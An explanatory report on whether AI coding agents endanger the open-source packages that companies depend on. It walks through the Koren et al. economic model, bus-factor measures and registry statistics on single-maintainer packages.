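# Enterprise dependence on open source and the risk that maintainers give up as AI agents write the code

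## The claim that AI coding puts companies' open-source software at risk

Open-source software has source code that anyone may use, change and share under a public licence. Almost all commercial programs use it. Programmers seldom write code that someone else has already written and given away, so much of the code in a bank's app or a retailer's web shop was written by people who have never worked for those companies.

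That code comes in packages. A package is a piece of reusable software that its author publishes in a registry, a public catalogue from which other programmers can download it. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and for Python it is PyPI. A maintainer reviews the changes that others propose to an open-source project, fixes bugs and publishes new versions. Some maintainers are paid, but many are volunteers. The work is never finished, because the phones, browsers and operating systems around the code keep changing, and code that nobody adapts to them eventually breaks.

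A package that other software needs in order to run is a dependency. Suppose a delivery company builds a web page on which customers can track their parcels. Its programmers pick two packages, one to fetch the data and one to draw a map, and each of these needs further packages. With invented names, the result is a small dependency tree:

```
parcel-tracking page
├── data-fetcher             direct
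│   └── redirect-handler     indirect
│       └── address-parser   indirect
└── map-drawer               direct
    └── address-parser       indirect
```

The programmers chose data-fetcher and map-drawer, so these are direct dependencies. Redirect-handler and address-parser are indirect dependencies, included only because other packages need them. The programmers may never have heard of address-parser, but a fault in it reaches the page by two routes. Real dependency trees are much larger. In *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (FT Weekend Magazine, 11 July 2026), the journalist Sam Learner put the number of packages in the Financial Times app at more than 2,000.

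Until recently a person picked at least the top layer of such a tree, but with vibe coding an AI agent can pick that too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in early 2025 for building software by telling an AI agent what is wanted, with little or no reading of the code. According to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It*, Karpathy had "throwaway weekend projects" in mind, and pasted error messages back into the tool without comment until they went away. The economics paper that started the present argument uses the term much more broadly, for any use of packages through an AI agent. Its definition includes a careful engineer who checks every line the agent writes but never visits the website of a package the agent picked. The package's maintainer can't distinguish this engineer from someone who never reads the code, because neither visits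 the site.

### The paper

On 23 January 2026, Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann posted a working paper titled *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. The four work at Central European University, Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, has since issued the paper in its own series.

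The claim is that an AI agent that selects and combines packages makes software cheaper to build, but the person instructing it no longer reads the documentation, reports bugs or asks questions. Many maintainers earn money, reputation or job offers through this direct engagement. If they have no other way to earn these returns, the argument goes, more vibe coding means that developers write and share fewer packages, the average quality of those packages falls, and users end up worse off even though each of them works faster.

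The opening words of that last sentence matter a good deal, and the title omits them. Koren and colleagues describe the paper as a call to action, not a prophecy of doom. It presents a mathematical model fitted to figures from earlier studies and does not count maintainers who have quit. Koren told Learner that the team began with standard models of international trade, in which firms offer products of differing quality and compete for buyers. The team thought open source was a fair analogy even though little money changes hands, since "every developer wants their package to be popular". The model does not include security flaws or any losses to companies from unfixed packages.

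### The person in Nebraska

In an interview with The Register, a technology news site, Koren said that maintainers of "marginally successful projects may lose their motivation and stop contributing". He added that the "proverbial 'random person in Nebraska' may give up", an image that has become associated with the paper. PC Gamer repeated his remarks on 28 January in *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*.

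The person in Nebraska comes from a cartoon in Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd. It shows a tall, unsteady pile of blocks labeled "all modern digital infrastructure". Much of the pile rests on one narrow block near the bottom, labeled as a project that "some random person in Nebraska has been thanklessly maintaining" since 2003. Programmers often cite the cartoon to make the point that very large systems can depend on the spare-time work of someone their owners could not name.

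The joke about the maintainer in Nebraska fits the model poorly, though, because it depends on the maintainer getting no thanks. If nobody read this person's documentation or bought anything from them, an AI agent that keeps readers and buyers away takes very little from them, and the economists' mechanism gives them no new reason to stop. Koren and colleagues come close to saying so in their list of limitations. They treat packages as alike in everything except quality, and grant that in practice some packages are infrastructure that few people see but a great deal of other software depends on. The person in Nebraska might still give up, but the cause would have to be something other than lost attention, unless the little attention they did get mattered to them a lot.

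Koren qualified the remark in the same interview, saying, "We don't think that large OSS [open-source software] projects will disappear overnight," and that high-quality projects can still thrive. He expected difficulty for new projects, which face a "cold start problem" because they have no users yet to recommend them, and for projects that were barely worth their maintainers' effort. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* used another quote from him as its subheading: "If the maintainers of small projects give up, who will produce the next Linux?" Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, began as one person's project.

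There are two different worries in these remarks. Packages that companies already run may lose their maintainers, and new packages may never be written. Both would harm companies, but only a package already in a company's software can let an attacker in. If a future Linux were never written, companies would have more expensive or worse tools some years later, and nobody would record it as an incident. The model is far more about packages that never appear, while the discussion of supply-chain risk that followed is nearly all about packages already in use.

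### How the commentary reached the enterprise

Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, discussed the paper on 2 February and added that agents tend to choose the packages most common in their training data, so better-known packages keep getting used and newer ones go unnoticed. By this reasoning, the effects would appear first in JavaScript and Python. Hackaday considered the economists' worries well warranted but the size of the impact unclear.

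During the same weeks, maintainers were also complaining about large numbers of contributions that outsiders had produced with AI and often had not read. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026) treated these contributions as the visible crisis and the economists' mechanism as the deeper one. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer tool cURL, had just ended a scheme that paid outsiders for finding security flaws. Mitchell Hashimoto had barred contributors from submitting AI-generated code to the terminal program Ghostty without approval, and Steve Ruiz had begun to automatically close every outside proposal to the drawing tool tldraw. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, published on 16 February, the developer Jeff Geerling described a similar rise in AI-generated contributions across more than 300 of his own projects.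 By then GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, had added a setting that turns off pull requests, the proposed changes that outsiders submit.

These complaints are close to opposites. The economists predict that maintainers will hear too little from their users, while Stenberg, Ruiz and Geerling hear too much. Both can be true if the contact that helps a maintainer (a reader who becomes a customer, a newcomer who learns the code and stays) declines while unwanted code piles up. But an increase in unwanted code is not evidence that helpful contact is declining, though much of the coverage treats it that way.

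On 18 February, Nkosinathi Ndlovu extended the argument to companies in an article for the South African news site TechCentral. It opened with the claim that vibe coding was harming the open-source ecosystem, "potentially exposing enterprises reliant on open-source software to risk". The paper supports the claim about the ecosystem. For the risk to enterprises, Ndlovu cites an estimate of what firms would have to spend if open-source software did not exist, which reflects how much they use it but not how likely it is to fail them.

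The specialists whom Ndlovu interviewed were mostly unconvinced. Calwyn Baldwin of Obsidian Systems rejected the idea that AI tools reduce engagement. Baldwin's colleague Bennie Kahler-Venter blamed undisciplined use of the tools, and Julian Gericke of LSD Open thought it was too early to tell. Both firms sell open-source services to enterprises, so they see at first hand what enterprises run. They have a commercial reason to call open source safe, but they may also sell more support when customers worry, so it isn't obvious how their interests affect their views. None of the three discussed what happens to a firm when a package it runs loses its maintainer.

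Sean Michael Kerner, an IT consultant, addresses this risk in a 2026 article, *Vibe coding is killing open source, increasing software risk*, which survives in a repost by Kapernikov. Kerner sees the danger in the middle of the dependency tree, below famous projects such as React and Kubernetes, where many programs rely on components that very few people maintain. Kerner argues that companies that already watch for packages with known flaws must now also ask whether anyone will keep maintaining the underlying projects.

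Kerner's two main examples of harm are a flaw found in the logging component Log4j in 2021 and an attacker's backdoor found in the compression tool XZ Utils in early 2024. Both are older than the term "vibe coding", so although they show that a problem in one package can affect many firms, they can't show that AI agents have made such problems more frequent. Kerner concedes that the shortage of maintenance came first but argues that vibe coding makes it worse. Some of the people Kerner quotes are less worried. Matt Farina of SUSE, which sells open-source software to companies, pointed out that fewer bug reports can be a relief to maintainers.

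Later writers have mostly combined the lost attention and the added work in one account. LeadDev's *AI-generated abandonware is hollowing out open source* (2026) did so on 20 May, and Learner followed in July with an extended comparison of software to sandwiches. In Learner's version, an exhausted dough maker retires. The machines keep running for a while, then something breaks and nobody is there to fix it. The sandwich shops, which barely knew where their bread came from, have to deal with the customers.

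In *The value of open source* (31 October 2026), the developer Hayden Bleasel argues nearly the reverse. Bleasel writes that AI is speeding things up for maintainers, and that people valued the community, the maintainers' understanding of the problem, and the ability to inspect and repair the code, rather than the code itself. Even so, Bleasel lists a growing number of maintainers who refuse all pull requests, and notes that Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source in April. Cal.com's developers kept working, but the public lost access to their later work, an outcome that most discussion of maintainers giving up overlooks.

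### The argument as a chain

The argument that companies are at risk combines six claims from these sources. It needs four of them to be true, plus at least one of the two about rewards and workload, since either might be enough to make a maintainer stop.

| Claim | Who argues it |
|---|---|
| Firms depend on packages that few people maintain | Munroe's cartoon, as a joke; Kerner, in Kapernikov's repost |
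| AI use cuts those people's rewards | Koren and colleagues |
| AI use adds to their work | Maintainers such as Stenberg and Geerling; InfoQ |
| Some of them stop | Koren and colleagues, for packages that developers no longer write or share; Koren in interviews, for maintainers who quit |
| Their packages decay, or somebody else takes them over | Learner on decay; Kerner on the attacker at XZ Utils |
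| Firms are harmed | TechCentral; Kerner |

The paper argues that rewards fall, but makes only part of the argument that developers will then stop. Developers in its model decide whether to build a package and whether to release it. They never abandon a package they have maintained for years, which is the event that would matter most to a company already running it. The paper mentions in passing that AI-generated reports took up hours of the cURL maintainer's time, but its model leaves out the time maintainers spend on review.

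Companies depended on a few overworked maintainers well before AI agents wrote code, and that dependence had already led to security incidents. AI would make this risk larger only if the maintainers who stop are ones whose packages companies run. Koren, quoted by InfoQ, expects popular libraries to keep finding sponsors and small, niche projects to suffer. If "niche" means that few programs use a package, most companies would hardly notice its loss. The danger to them is losing packages like address-parser in the tree above, which almost nobody has heard of but a great many programs contain.

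## How much company software depends on a few maintainers

Companies rarely publish their own code, so outsiders usually can't look up which packages it contains. The most quoted figures come from Black Duck, a firm that audits other companies' code for a fee. Its *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) pools anonymized results from 947 commercial codebases that the firm audited between November 2024 and October 2025. Customers ordered these audits ahead of a merger or acquisition, to check compliance with regulations, or to review their own risks, so the codebases are not a random sample of company software. Makers of business software supplied 415 of them, and a program that a factory wrote years ago to track its own stock would probably never be audited.

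Open source appeared in 98% of these codebases. The average codebase had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier, and 64% of the components in a typical codebase were indirect dependencies. Most components are packages, but the auditors also count code pasted in by hand. They found 84% of the components by reading the files that list a program's dependencies, and the other 16% only by searching the code itself.

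Black Duck sells scanning tools, so it gains when companies worry about what is in their software. The 98% is still easy to believe, given how programmers work. The average of 1,180 components is harder to interpret, because a few enormous codebases can raise an average. In the same audits, the average codebase had 84,499 files, but the median, the codebase in the middle of the ranking, had 21,672. Black Duck gives no median for components, and a typical codebase may well have far fewer than 1,180.

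Still, the average has more than doubled since the 2024 edition, which put it at 526. Black Duck partly links the growth in codebases to AI coding assistants, mainly because the timing fits, but says they are probably only one of several causes. Its customers also change from year to year, which could move the average even if people wrote software the same way.

In 93% of codebases, the auditors also found components with no development in at least two years. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it would be odd to find none among a thousand components. The percentage doesn't show how many such components a codebase has, or whether their maintainers left or had nothing more to fix.

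### The $8.8 trillion estimate

A count of components shows that companies use open source, but not what they would lose without it. In January 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate the monetary value of open source in a Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*. Economists normally value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. That method fails for open source because it is usually free and people can copy it without telling anyone.

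*Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains that the three economists used the labour cost of writing the code again as the price. They measured the quantity by combining two datasets. Census II, a joint effort of the Linux Foundation and Harvard, counts the open-source libraries inside software that companies sell. BuiltWith covers the open-source software in companies' websites.

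If address-parser, the invented package in the dependency tree above, vanished, one programmer might rewrite it for everybody for $20,000. If 3,000 companies used it and each had to write its own, they would spend $60 million in total. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou made both calculations for the most widely used open-source software, and estimated that writing it all once would cost $4.15 billion, while having each company rebuild whatever it uses would cost $8.8 trillion. The larger sum is about 2,100 times the smaller, so each package had an average of roughly 2,100 companies using it, with expensive packages counting for more.

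The factor of 3.5 follows from the $8.8 trillion, as Whitacre (2024) shows in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. The economists put companies' actual spending on software in 2020 at $3.4 trillion. Adding $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, a little over 3.5 times that amount. Nagle himself summarizes this as companies spending "3.5 times more", which is imprecise because the 3.5 includes existing spending. The extra spending is about 2.6 times what they already spend.

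TechCentral repeated the imprecise wording and added some of its own. It wrote that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on "software development" without open source, but the $3.4 trillion covers software in general, including what companies buy. It also described the $8.8 trillion as the cost of replacing open source with "proprietary builds", which is correct only if it means that each company builds its own replacement rather than buying commercial products. A year after the study, Hoffmann also did not separate building from buying, writing that companies would have to "buy or develop" the systems themselves.

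The distinction matters because buying is much cheaper than rewriting. Whitacre, who has made similar estimates, objected that if open source disappeared, companies would not each rewrite thousands of packages, because somebody would write each package once and sell it to the rest. The economists calculated this case in an appendix and got $177 million, about 0.005% of what companies spend on software. Whitacre concluded that the 3.5 figure almost disappears. But the $177 million is also hard to accept, because it is less than a twentieth of what the same economists say it would cost to write the code once, and a seller would have to earn that cost back.

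The $8.8 trillion is the wrong figure for the risk that maintainers give up, because it assumes that all open source is gone and that companies can't share replacements. When one maintainer stops, the existing code stays public, and a single repair can serve every company that uses it. The cost of writing the code once is a closer guide to the cost of replacing it, though it leaves out the damage a fault might do before someone fixes it.

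According to the study's abstract, which Willison (2024) quoted, 5% of open-source developers created 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value. heise online's *Harvard study* attributes some 95% of the value to about 3,000 developers worldwide. Whitacre had assumed that a sustainable open-source community would need between 10,000 and 100,000 engineers, but after reading the study thought this was probably off by a factor of ten. However, the 3,000 are the people who wrote the code, and some of them may have left their projects years ago.

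### The bus factor

Programmers use the term "bus factor" for the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before a project stalled. The worst possible score is 1. *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (2024) defines it more generally as the number of key developers "who would need to be incapacitated" before the project could not proceed.

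Nobody can test a project's bus factor directly, so researchers estimate it from the commit history, which records each saved set of changes to the code with its author's name. CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open-source communities, describes a simple method in *Contributor Absence Factor*, its newer name for the bus factor. The method ranks contributors by how much they contributed, then adds up their shares from the top until the total reaches 50%. The bus factor is the number of people included in that total.

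Suppose five people have made 1,000 commits to address-parser:

| Contributor | Commits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 520 | 52% |
| Ben | 180 | 70% |
| Chloe | 130 | 83% |
| Dev | 100 | 93% |
| Emma | 70 | 100% |

Ana alone passes the 50% threshold, so the bus factor is 1. Some researchers use 80% instead. Reaching that threshold takes Ana, Ben and Chloe, so the same project has a bus factor of 3. Two published bus factors are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same threshold.

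The commit history can also mislead about who matters today. Ana may still top the table even if she left three years ago and the project has continued without her. Emma, who comes last, may have the only account that can publish new versions on npm. If she disappeared, the other four could keep improving the code but couldn't release it through npm as usual.

Daniel Stenberg of cURL made a similar complaint in *The curl bus factor* (2017). Tools can count commits or lines of code, but those counts don't show who answers questions on the mailing list, and someone who never changed a piece of code may still understand it well. Modeling Languages' *What's the bus factor of your software project?* describes more elaborate tools that go through a project file by file and weigh later changes to each line. They give a better estimate of who knows which part of the code, but they still rely on what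 people changed.

Despite these faults, the bus factor is far more informative than the list of contributors on a project's GitHub page, where someone who corrected one typo counts the same as the person who wrote most of the code. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* reports that pandas, a popular Python package for data analysis, listed more than 1,400 contributors, but four of them made nearly half of all commits in 2018. Fastlane, a tool for app developers, listed over 900 contributors, and four people made more than 70% of its commits that year.

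### Packages with one maintainer

Black Duck's audits cover the contents of company software, but the figures on maintainers come from package registries. For its npm figures, Open Source Security (2025), a software security blog, used ecosyste.ms, which catalogues 11.8 million open-source projects. About 7 million of these projects have a single maintainer, and the catalogue has no maintainer count for another 4 million.

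Most of those projects have hardly any users, so the blogger looked at popular packages separately. About 13,000 npm packages had more than a million downloads in the month of the count, and roughly half of them had one maintainer. That share changed little at higher download thresholds until the threshold reached a billion a month. Only ten packages had that many downloads, and nine of them had more than one maintainer.

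About 900,000 people maintain npm's 4 million single-maintainer packages, an average of more than four each. A company that uses twenty such packages may depend on far fewer than twenty people, and losing one of them could leave it with several unmaintained packages at once.

None of this is new. Increment cites a 2014 study by the consultancy Bocoup in which 93% of npm packages had just one maintainer.

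Download counts are a rough guide to a package's importance, partly because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) instead uses the dependencies between Python packages. It covers 718,750 packages collected from PyPI in February 2026, with about 2 million dependencies between them, and examines how much harm would result if any one package stopped being maintained.

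Their measure starts with a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on a project's activity over the previous 90 days. They multiply the change in a package's score by the number of packages that contain it, directly or indirectly, counting the package itself:

*impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages affected*

If address-parser has a score of 6 and 2,000 packages depend on it, the ecosystem loses 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 points when address-parser is no longer maintained at all. Tsakpinis and colleagues then divided each package's loss by the total loss if all maintenance on PyPI stopped. They did the same for gains, raising every score to 10.

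Just 730 packages, or 0.1% of the registry, accounted for 82% of the possible loss and 80% of the possible gain. Of these, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer. That share is close to the npm result, although the two counts cover different programming languages and define an important package differently.

But the method for counting maintainers was crude. If a package's code was in a personal GitHub account, Tsakpinis and colleagues counted one maintainer, even if other people helped. If it was in an organization's shared account, they counted every member they could find. The 419 packages not counted as single-maintainer average about 75 people each, which can't be the number who look after a package. Many of those members have presumably never worked on it. So some of the 311 packages counted as having one maintainer have more help, while some of the 419 may depend on one or two people.

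The 730 are the packages that matter most to other Python packages on PyPI, and a list of those that matter most to companies might look somewhat different. The model gives equal weight to every package that depends on others, whether it is a student's abandoned experiment or a package that thousands of firms run. It also leaves out the private programs in which companies use these packages.

### Volunteers, foundations and companies

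The npm and PyPI counts do not separate paid maintainers from unpaid ones. A project's only maintainer may be paid, and a project with twenty regular contributors may pay none of them.

cURL shows how mixed a project can be. Its maintainers estimate that its core component has more than 20 billion installations, and its website lists over 3,000 contributors. Stenberg told Learner that he has long been the only person working on it full time. The others are volunteers who "tend to come and go", and he doesn't know who will still be there tomorrow. So even a famous project with funding can have one person at its centre and a changing group of unpaid helpers around him.

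*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) tried to sort critical projects by who supports them. The study used the package collection of NixOS, a version of Linux, because it includes basic system software such as cURL and the encryption library OpenSSL, which registries for a single programming language leave out. From the collection's 82,011 packages, the researchers picked the 200 with the most influence over others, counting direct and indirect dependencies. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries left 165 projects.

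The largest group was projects with a single maintainer for whom the researchers could find no affiliation. Projects backed by a nonprofit, such as the GNOME Foundation, came second, and those backed by a company came third. These findings are the best available evidence of how much critical software relies on volunteers, but they probably overstate the volunteers' share. The researchers looked for affiliations by hand, so they could have missed a maintainer whose employer allows a day a week for the project but who never mentions it in public.

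The same 165 projects had a median bus factor of 6, using the 80% threshold, even though so many had a lone maintainer. This is probably because the researchers counted every commit since each project began, and most of the projects were between 10 and 20 years old. A project that five people built and then left to a sixth can have a bus factor of 6 but only one active maintainer.

Company backing reduces a project's dependence on individuals but makes it depend on the company. CHAOSS measures this with the elephant factor, which works like the bus factor but counts organizations instead of people. In one of CHAOSS's examples, eight organizations make 2,475 commits. The two largest contributors make 1,000 and 433 of them, which together is more than half, so the elephant factor is 2. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all worked for the same firm, address-parser would have a bus factor of 3 at the 80%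 threshold but an elephant factor of 1. The project could cope with any one of them falling ill, but a budget cut at their employer could remove all three at once.

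## What the economic model says about maintainers giving up

When a package's only maintainer stops, the companies that depend on it have a problem. Koren and colleagues offer a reason why AI agents might cause maintainers to stop. In their model, developers release a package when the users it attracts bring in enough to cover the cost, and AI agents reduce what each user brings in.

### Building and releasing a package

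Suppose a developer wants to write a package that draws maps. Building it costs $1,000, nearly all of it in time. The developer then finds out how good it is and decides whether to release it, which costs another $5,000. The economists call this second sum τ (tau) and describe it as the fixed cost of packaging and sharing a project. Their model has no separate cost for upkeep, so τ must also include years of bug fixes and new versions.

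In return, each user is worth something to the developer in sales, donations, reputation or job offers. If a user is worth $1, the map package needs 5,000 users before releasing it pays:

*release if reward per user × number of users ≥ τ*

The economists assume that package quality follows a Pareto distribution, a pattern also seen in incomes, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The chance that a package's quality exceeds some level x is x^−γ, where the lowest possible quality is 1 and γ (gamma) is 3. One package in eight is therefore more than twice as good as the worst, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good. Another parameter, σ (sigma), describes how strongly users favor better packages. The paper sets σ to 1.5, so a package that is twice as good gets about 2.8 times as many users.

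Suppose a million users each pick one package, so together they are worth $1 million to developers. With these values of γ and σ, the average released package earns twice τ, or $10,000, so the $1 million supports 100 packages. Developers keep starting projects until the profit they can expect from a release just covers the cost of building, which happens here at 500 projects. Building all 500 costs $500,000 and releasing the best 100 costs another $500,000. The total equals the $1 million that users bring in, so developers break even on average, though a few do very well.

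Developers also use packages themselves, so a better selection makes new ones cheaper to build. The parameter β (beta) sets the strength of this effect. When β is 1/3, a 10% improvement in the packages on offer makes building about 3% cheaper. Koren and colleagues call this feedback "software-begets-software". It also works in reverse, so a worse selection makes new packages more expensive to build.

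### Cheaper building against lost rewards

In the model, a user first picks a package, then decides whether to work with it directly or let an AI agent handle it. Users who work with it directly read its documentation and may notice what else the developer sells. The share of users who choose the agent is v. If agents are as productive as direct use, v is one half, because some people prefer each way of working. If θ (theta), which describes how readily users switch between the two, is 3, v reaches 0.7 when agents are only about a third more productive than direct use.

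At v = 0.7, having an agent available makes a given package about 49% more useful to the average user. It also lowers developers' building costs by about 12%.

The harm comes from an assumption that the economists call the traditional business model, in which people who use a package through an agent bring its developer nothing. The average reward per user therefore falls in proportion to 1 − v, where v is the share of users who go through an agent. In the example, it drops from $1 to 30 cents. PC Gamer reported that the company behind Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages, has blamed AI for a loss of this kind, but the model assumes this loss for every project.

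Koren and colleagues first consider the short run, when developers use AI agents but their users still visit the project's pages. Rewards stay at $1 and building gets cheaper, so developers start 581 projects instead of 500. They still release only 100, because the users' $1 million can't pay for more. The best 100 of 581 projects are on average 5% better than the best 100 of 500, and users gain by the same amount. The number of unreleased projects grows from 400 to 481, which the economists connect to complaints about worthless AI-generated code piling up in public.

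Actual counts of new packages fit this case only loosely. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), a post on the website of Answer.AI, a research lab, at first reported no obvious increase in the rate at which people created Python packages. An April update added that new packages on PyPI had passed 25,000 in March 2026, nearly double the number in March 2025. The short-run case has more projects but no more releases, so a near-doubling of releases is a surprise. Perhaps many of these packages aren't releases in the economists' sense, since uploading a file to PyPI takes almost no work and τ is supposed to cover the work of making a package usable by strangers. The post itself raises the question of whether anyone will maintain them. Alternatively, AI may have reduced the work of releasing software as well as building it, which the model does not allow for.

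In the long run, users switch to agents too and rewards fall. The number of shared packages falls to 1 − v, or 30% of what it was. The other three results are also powers of 1 − v, and the exponents take only a little arithmetic:

- First, 1/σ − 1/θ = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This compares how much users lose from having fewer packages with how much they gain from the agent.
- The feedback from software to software adds a factor η = 1 − β/γ = 8/9.
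- The exponent for projects built is 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η = 1 + (1/9)/(8/9) = 1.125.
- The exponent for average quality is β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(γη) = 1/24, or about 0.042.
- The exponent for user welfare, meaning how useful the whole selection of packages is to the average user, is 1/3 + 1/24 = 0.375.

| Long-run result | Formula | At v = 0.7 | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared packages | 1 − v | 30% | 100 → 30 |
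| Projects built | (1 − v)^1.125 | 26% | 500 → 129 |
| Average quality | (1 − v)^0.042 | 95% | |
| User welfare | (1 − v)^0.375 | 64% | |

AI agents make projects cheaper to build, but the saving is too small to offset the large loss of income. The fall in rewards alone would reduce the number of projects to 22% of its former level. The help that developers get from AI raises that by about 16%, to 26%. The saving also disappears as the number of packages falls. With only 30 packages to build on instead of 100, a new project costs $1,162, compared with $1,000 before anyone had an AI agent.

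Users end up worse off even though agents make each package 49% more useful. They have far fewer packages to choose from, which by itself would cut welfare to 45% of its former level, and the added usefulness makes up only part of that loss. No individual user has a reason to return to direct use, because one person reading the documentation wouldn't bring any packages back. Koren and colleagues also prove that there are too few packages even without AI, as long as developers receive less than the full value of their work to users. They estimate development costs at roughly 0.1% of that value.

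The value v = 0.7 is illustrative, and nobody has measured v. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions within two years of its arrival, but that share of code doesn't measure v, because programmers can let an AI agent write a function and still read the documentation of the package it calls. User welfare would fall to 77% at v = 0.5 and to 42% at v = 0.9.

### Whether existing maintainers would quit

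These results all compare one settled state with another, and nobody in the model abandons a package after releasing it. Koren's remark that some maintainers might stop contributing therefore goes a little beyond the model.

The paper doesn't calculate whether maintainers would quit, but its formulas can be used to do so if τ is treated as a yearly cost. If nobody adds a new project to the 100 released packages and the reward per user falls to 30 cents, the map package's 6,000 users bring in $1,800 a year instead of $6,000. Its costs are $5,000 a year, so the maintainer stops. Maintainers of other packages with few users stop too, and their users move to the packages that are left. This continues until the remaining packages have enough users to cover their costs at the lower rate.

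Seventy of the 100 packages go. The fraction of users who were already with the 30 survivors is

*(1 − v)^((γ − σ)/γ) = 0.3^0.5 ≈ 0.55*

so the 70 that left had served about 45% of users. The smallest survivor had some 9,100 users before and has about 16,700 afterwards, just enough to bring in $5,000.

This supports Koren's remark about marginally successful projects and his view that large ones won't disappear overnight. It does not support his example of the person in Nebraska, because the packages that disappear are those with the fewest users, and an enormous number of programs depend on the Nebraska project.

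Address-parser, the invented package at the bottom of the delivery company's dependency tree, has the same problem. Suppose half a million programs contain it but only 200 people have ever visited its website. If every program counts as a user, then in the model its maintainer earns a very large income and is one of the last to leave. If only the 200 visitors count, the package never came close to the 5,000 users it needed, and under the model its maintainer would not have released it. The maintainer presumably released it for reasons that had little to do with attention. Bleasel describes developers like this, who publish code because it makes other programmers' lives easier and expect nothing in return.

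According to the paper's introduction, the minimum quality that makes a project worth releasing rises. This holds only while the number of projects is fixed, as in this example, where the threshold rises by 49%. In the paper's long-run result, the threshold is about 5% lower than at the start. Only 129 projects then compete for users instead of 500, so a slightly worse one can still be worth releasing. A company would first see the weaker packages disappear, and later find that the newer ones were slightly worse than those it used to have.

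The average user in this example is also no worse off than before. The surviving packages are better than those that left, and the agent makes them more useful still, which together exactly offset having fewer to choose from. The exact balance is a coincidence of the values chosen. With the paper's own numbers, then, the whole 36% loss of welfare in the long run comes from projects that nobody builds, and none of it from maintainers who quit.

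That conclusion depends on users moving to another package as soon as a maintainer leaves, and real users often stay. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 GitHub repositories that hold the code of critical packages. Only 3,533 of them had received a commit, other than a merge, in the year to 29 July 2026. The other 38% were still on the list of critical packages. Many may be finished and need no changes, but a package can clearly remain important without anyone working on it. A company that keeps using a package after its maintainer has left does not get the better replacement it would get in the model.

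### How much depends on the assumptions

The most striking result, that the number of shared packages falls to 30% of its earlier level, does not depend on σ, θ or β. The number of packages depends on the total reward divided by τ, and the economists assume that the total reward falls by 70%. The result therefore follows directly from assuming the traditional business model and a fixed τ. The rest of the model adds the consequences for new projects, quality and users.

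Koren and colleagues also consider developers who get part of their reward from sources that don't depend on how people use a package, such as grants or contracts with companies. If those sources provided half the reward, the average would fall from $1 to 65 cents instead of 30 cents, and 65 of the 100 packages would remain. The economists calculate that they would have to provide most of the reward for developers to keep building as many projects as before. The size of the decline therefore depends mainly on how many developers depend on direct attention for their reward, which has to be measured because it can't be derived from the model.

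The values of σ and θ greatly affect users, as the formulas show at v = 0.7. The table keeps γ at twice σ because the economists' data on GitHub projects determine only the ratio of γ to σ.

| σ | θ | How much more useful agents make a package | Shared packages | Projects built | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 35% | 30% | 25% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 49% | 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 83% | 30% | 28% | 80% |
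| 1.2 | 3 | 49% | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 49% | 30% | 29% | 92% |

A high θ means that people switch to an agent for even a slight advantage, so the advantage may still be modest when 70% have switched. The economists took θ from experiments, published in 2023 and 2025, in which AI assistance made programmers 26% to 56% more productive. One of them tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code, and an agent that can complete a whole task may well save more time. If agents made packages about 2.2 times as useful, θ would equal σ and users would lose nothing, even with 70% of the packages gone. Koren and colleagues rule this out by assuming that θ is greater than σ. They reason that two ways of using the same package are closer substitutes than two different packages, which sounds reasonable, but the assumption determines in advance whether users gain or lose.

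The evidence for σ is weaker. Nobody has estimated it for open source, so the economists borrowed a value of 1.5 from Clements and Ohashi, who studied how the range of video games affected console sales in the United States between 1994 and 2002. They consider 1.5 an upper limit because packages are probably harder to swap than games. Packages could instead be easier to swap, since a programmer with a working package for reading dates has no use for a second one, while someone who owns one adventure game may want another. But a package for drawing maps can't replace one for reading dates, and the model puts both in the same pool. A σ of 2.5 would reduce the loss to users from 36% to 8%, while 1.2 would increase it to 50%.

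β matters less. Koren and colleagues also try a value of 2/3, which would leave 21% of projects and 60% of user welfare.

The ratio of γ to σ determines how strongly users concentrate on the best packages and affects which maintainers leave. The economists estimate it from GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars are a poor measure of use. In *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, MetaGPT has 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's toolkit has 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads a month.

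Actual use may also be far more concentrated than the model assumes. With the paper's values, the top 0.1% of packages have about 3% of all users. Tsakpinis and colleagues attributed 82% of the possible harm from lost maintenance on PyPI to the top 0.1%. Their measure counts dependent packages, not users, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But if use were that concentrated, the 70 packages lost in the example would have served about 3% of users instead of 45%. That would be a much smaller problem for most companies, provided that the maintainers with the fewest users are the ones who leave.

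### The cost of upkeep

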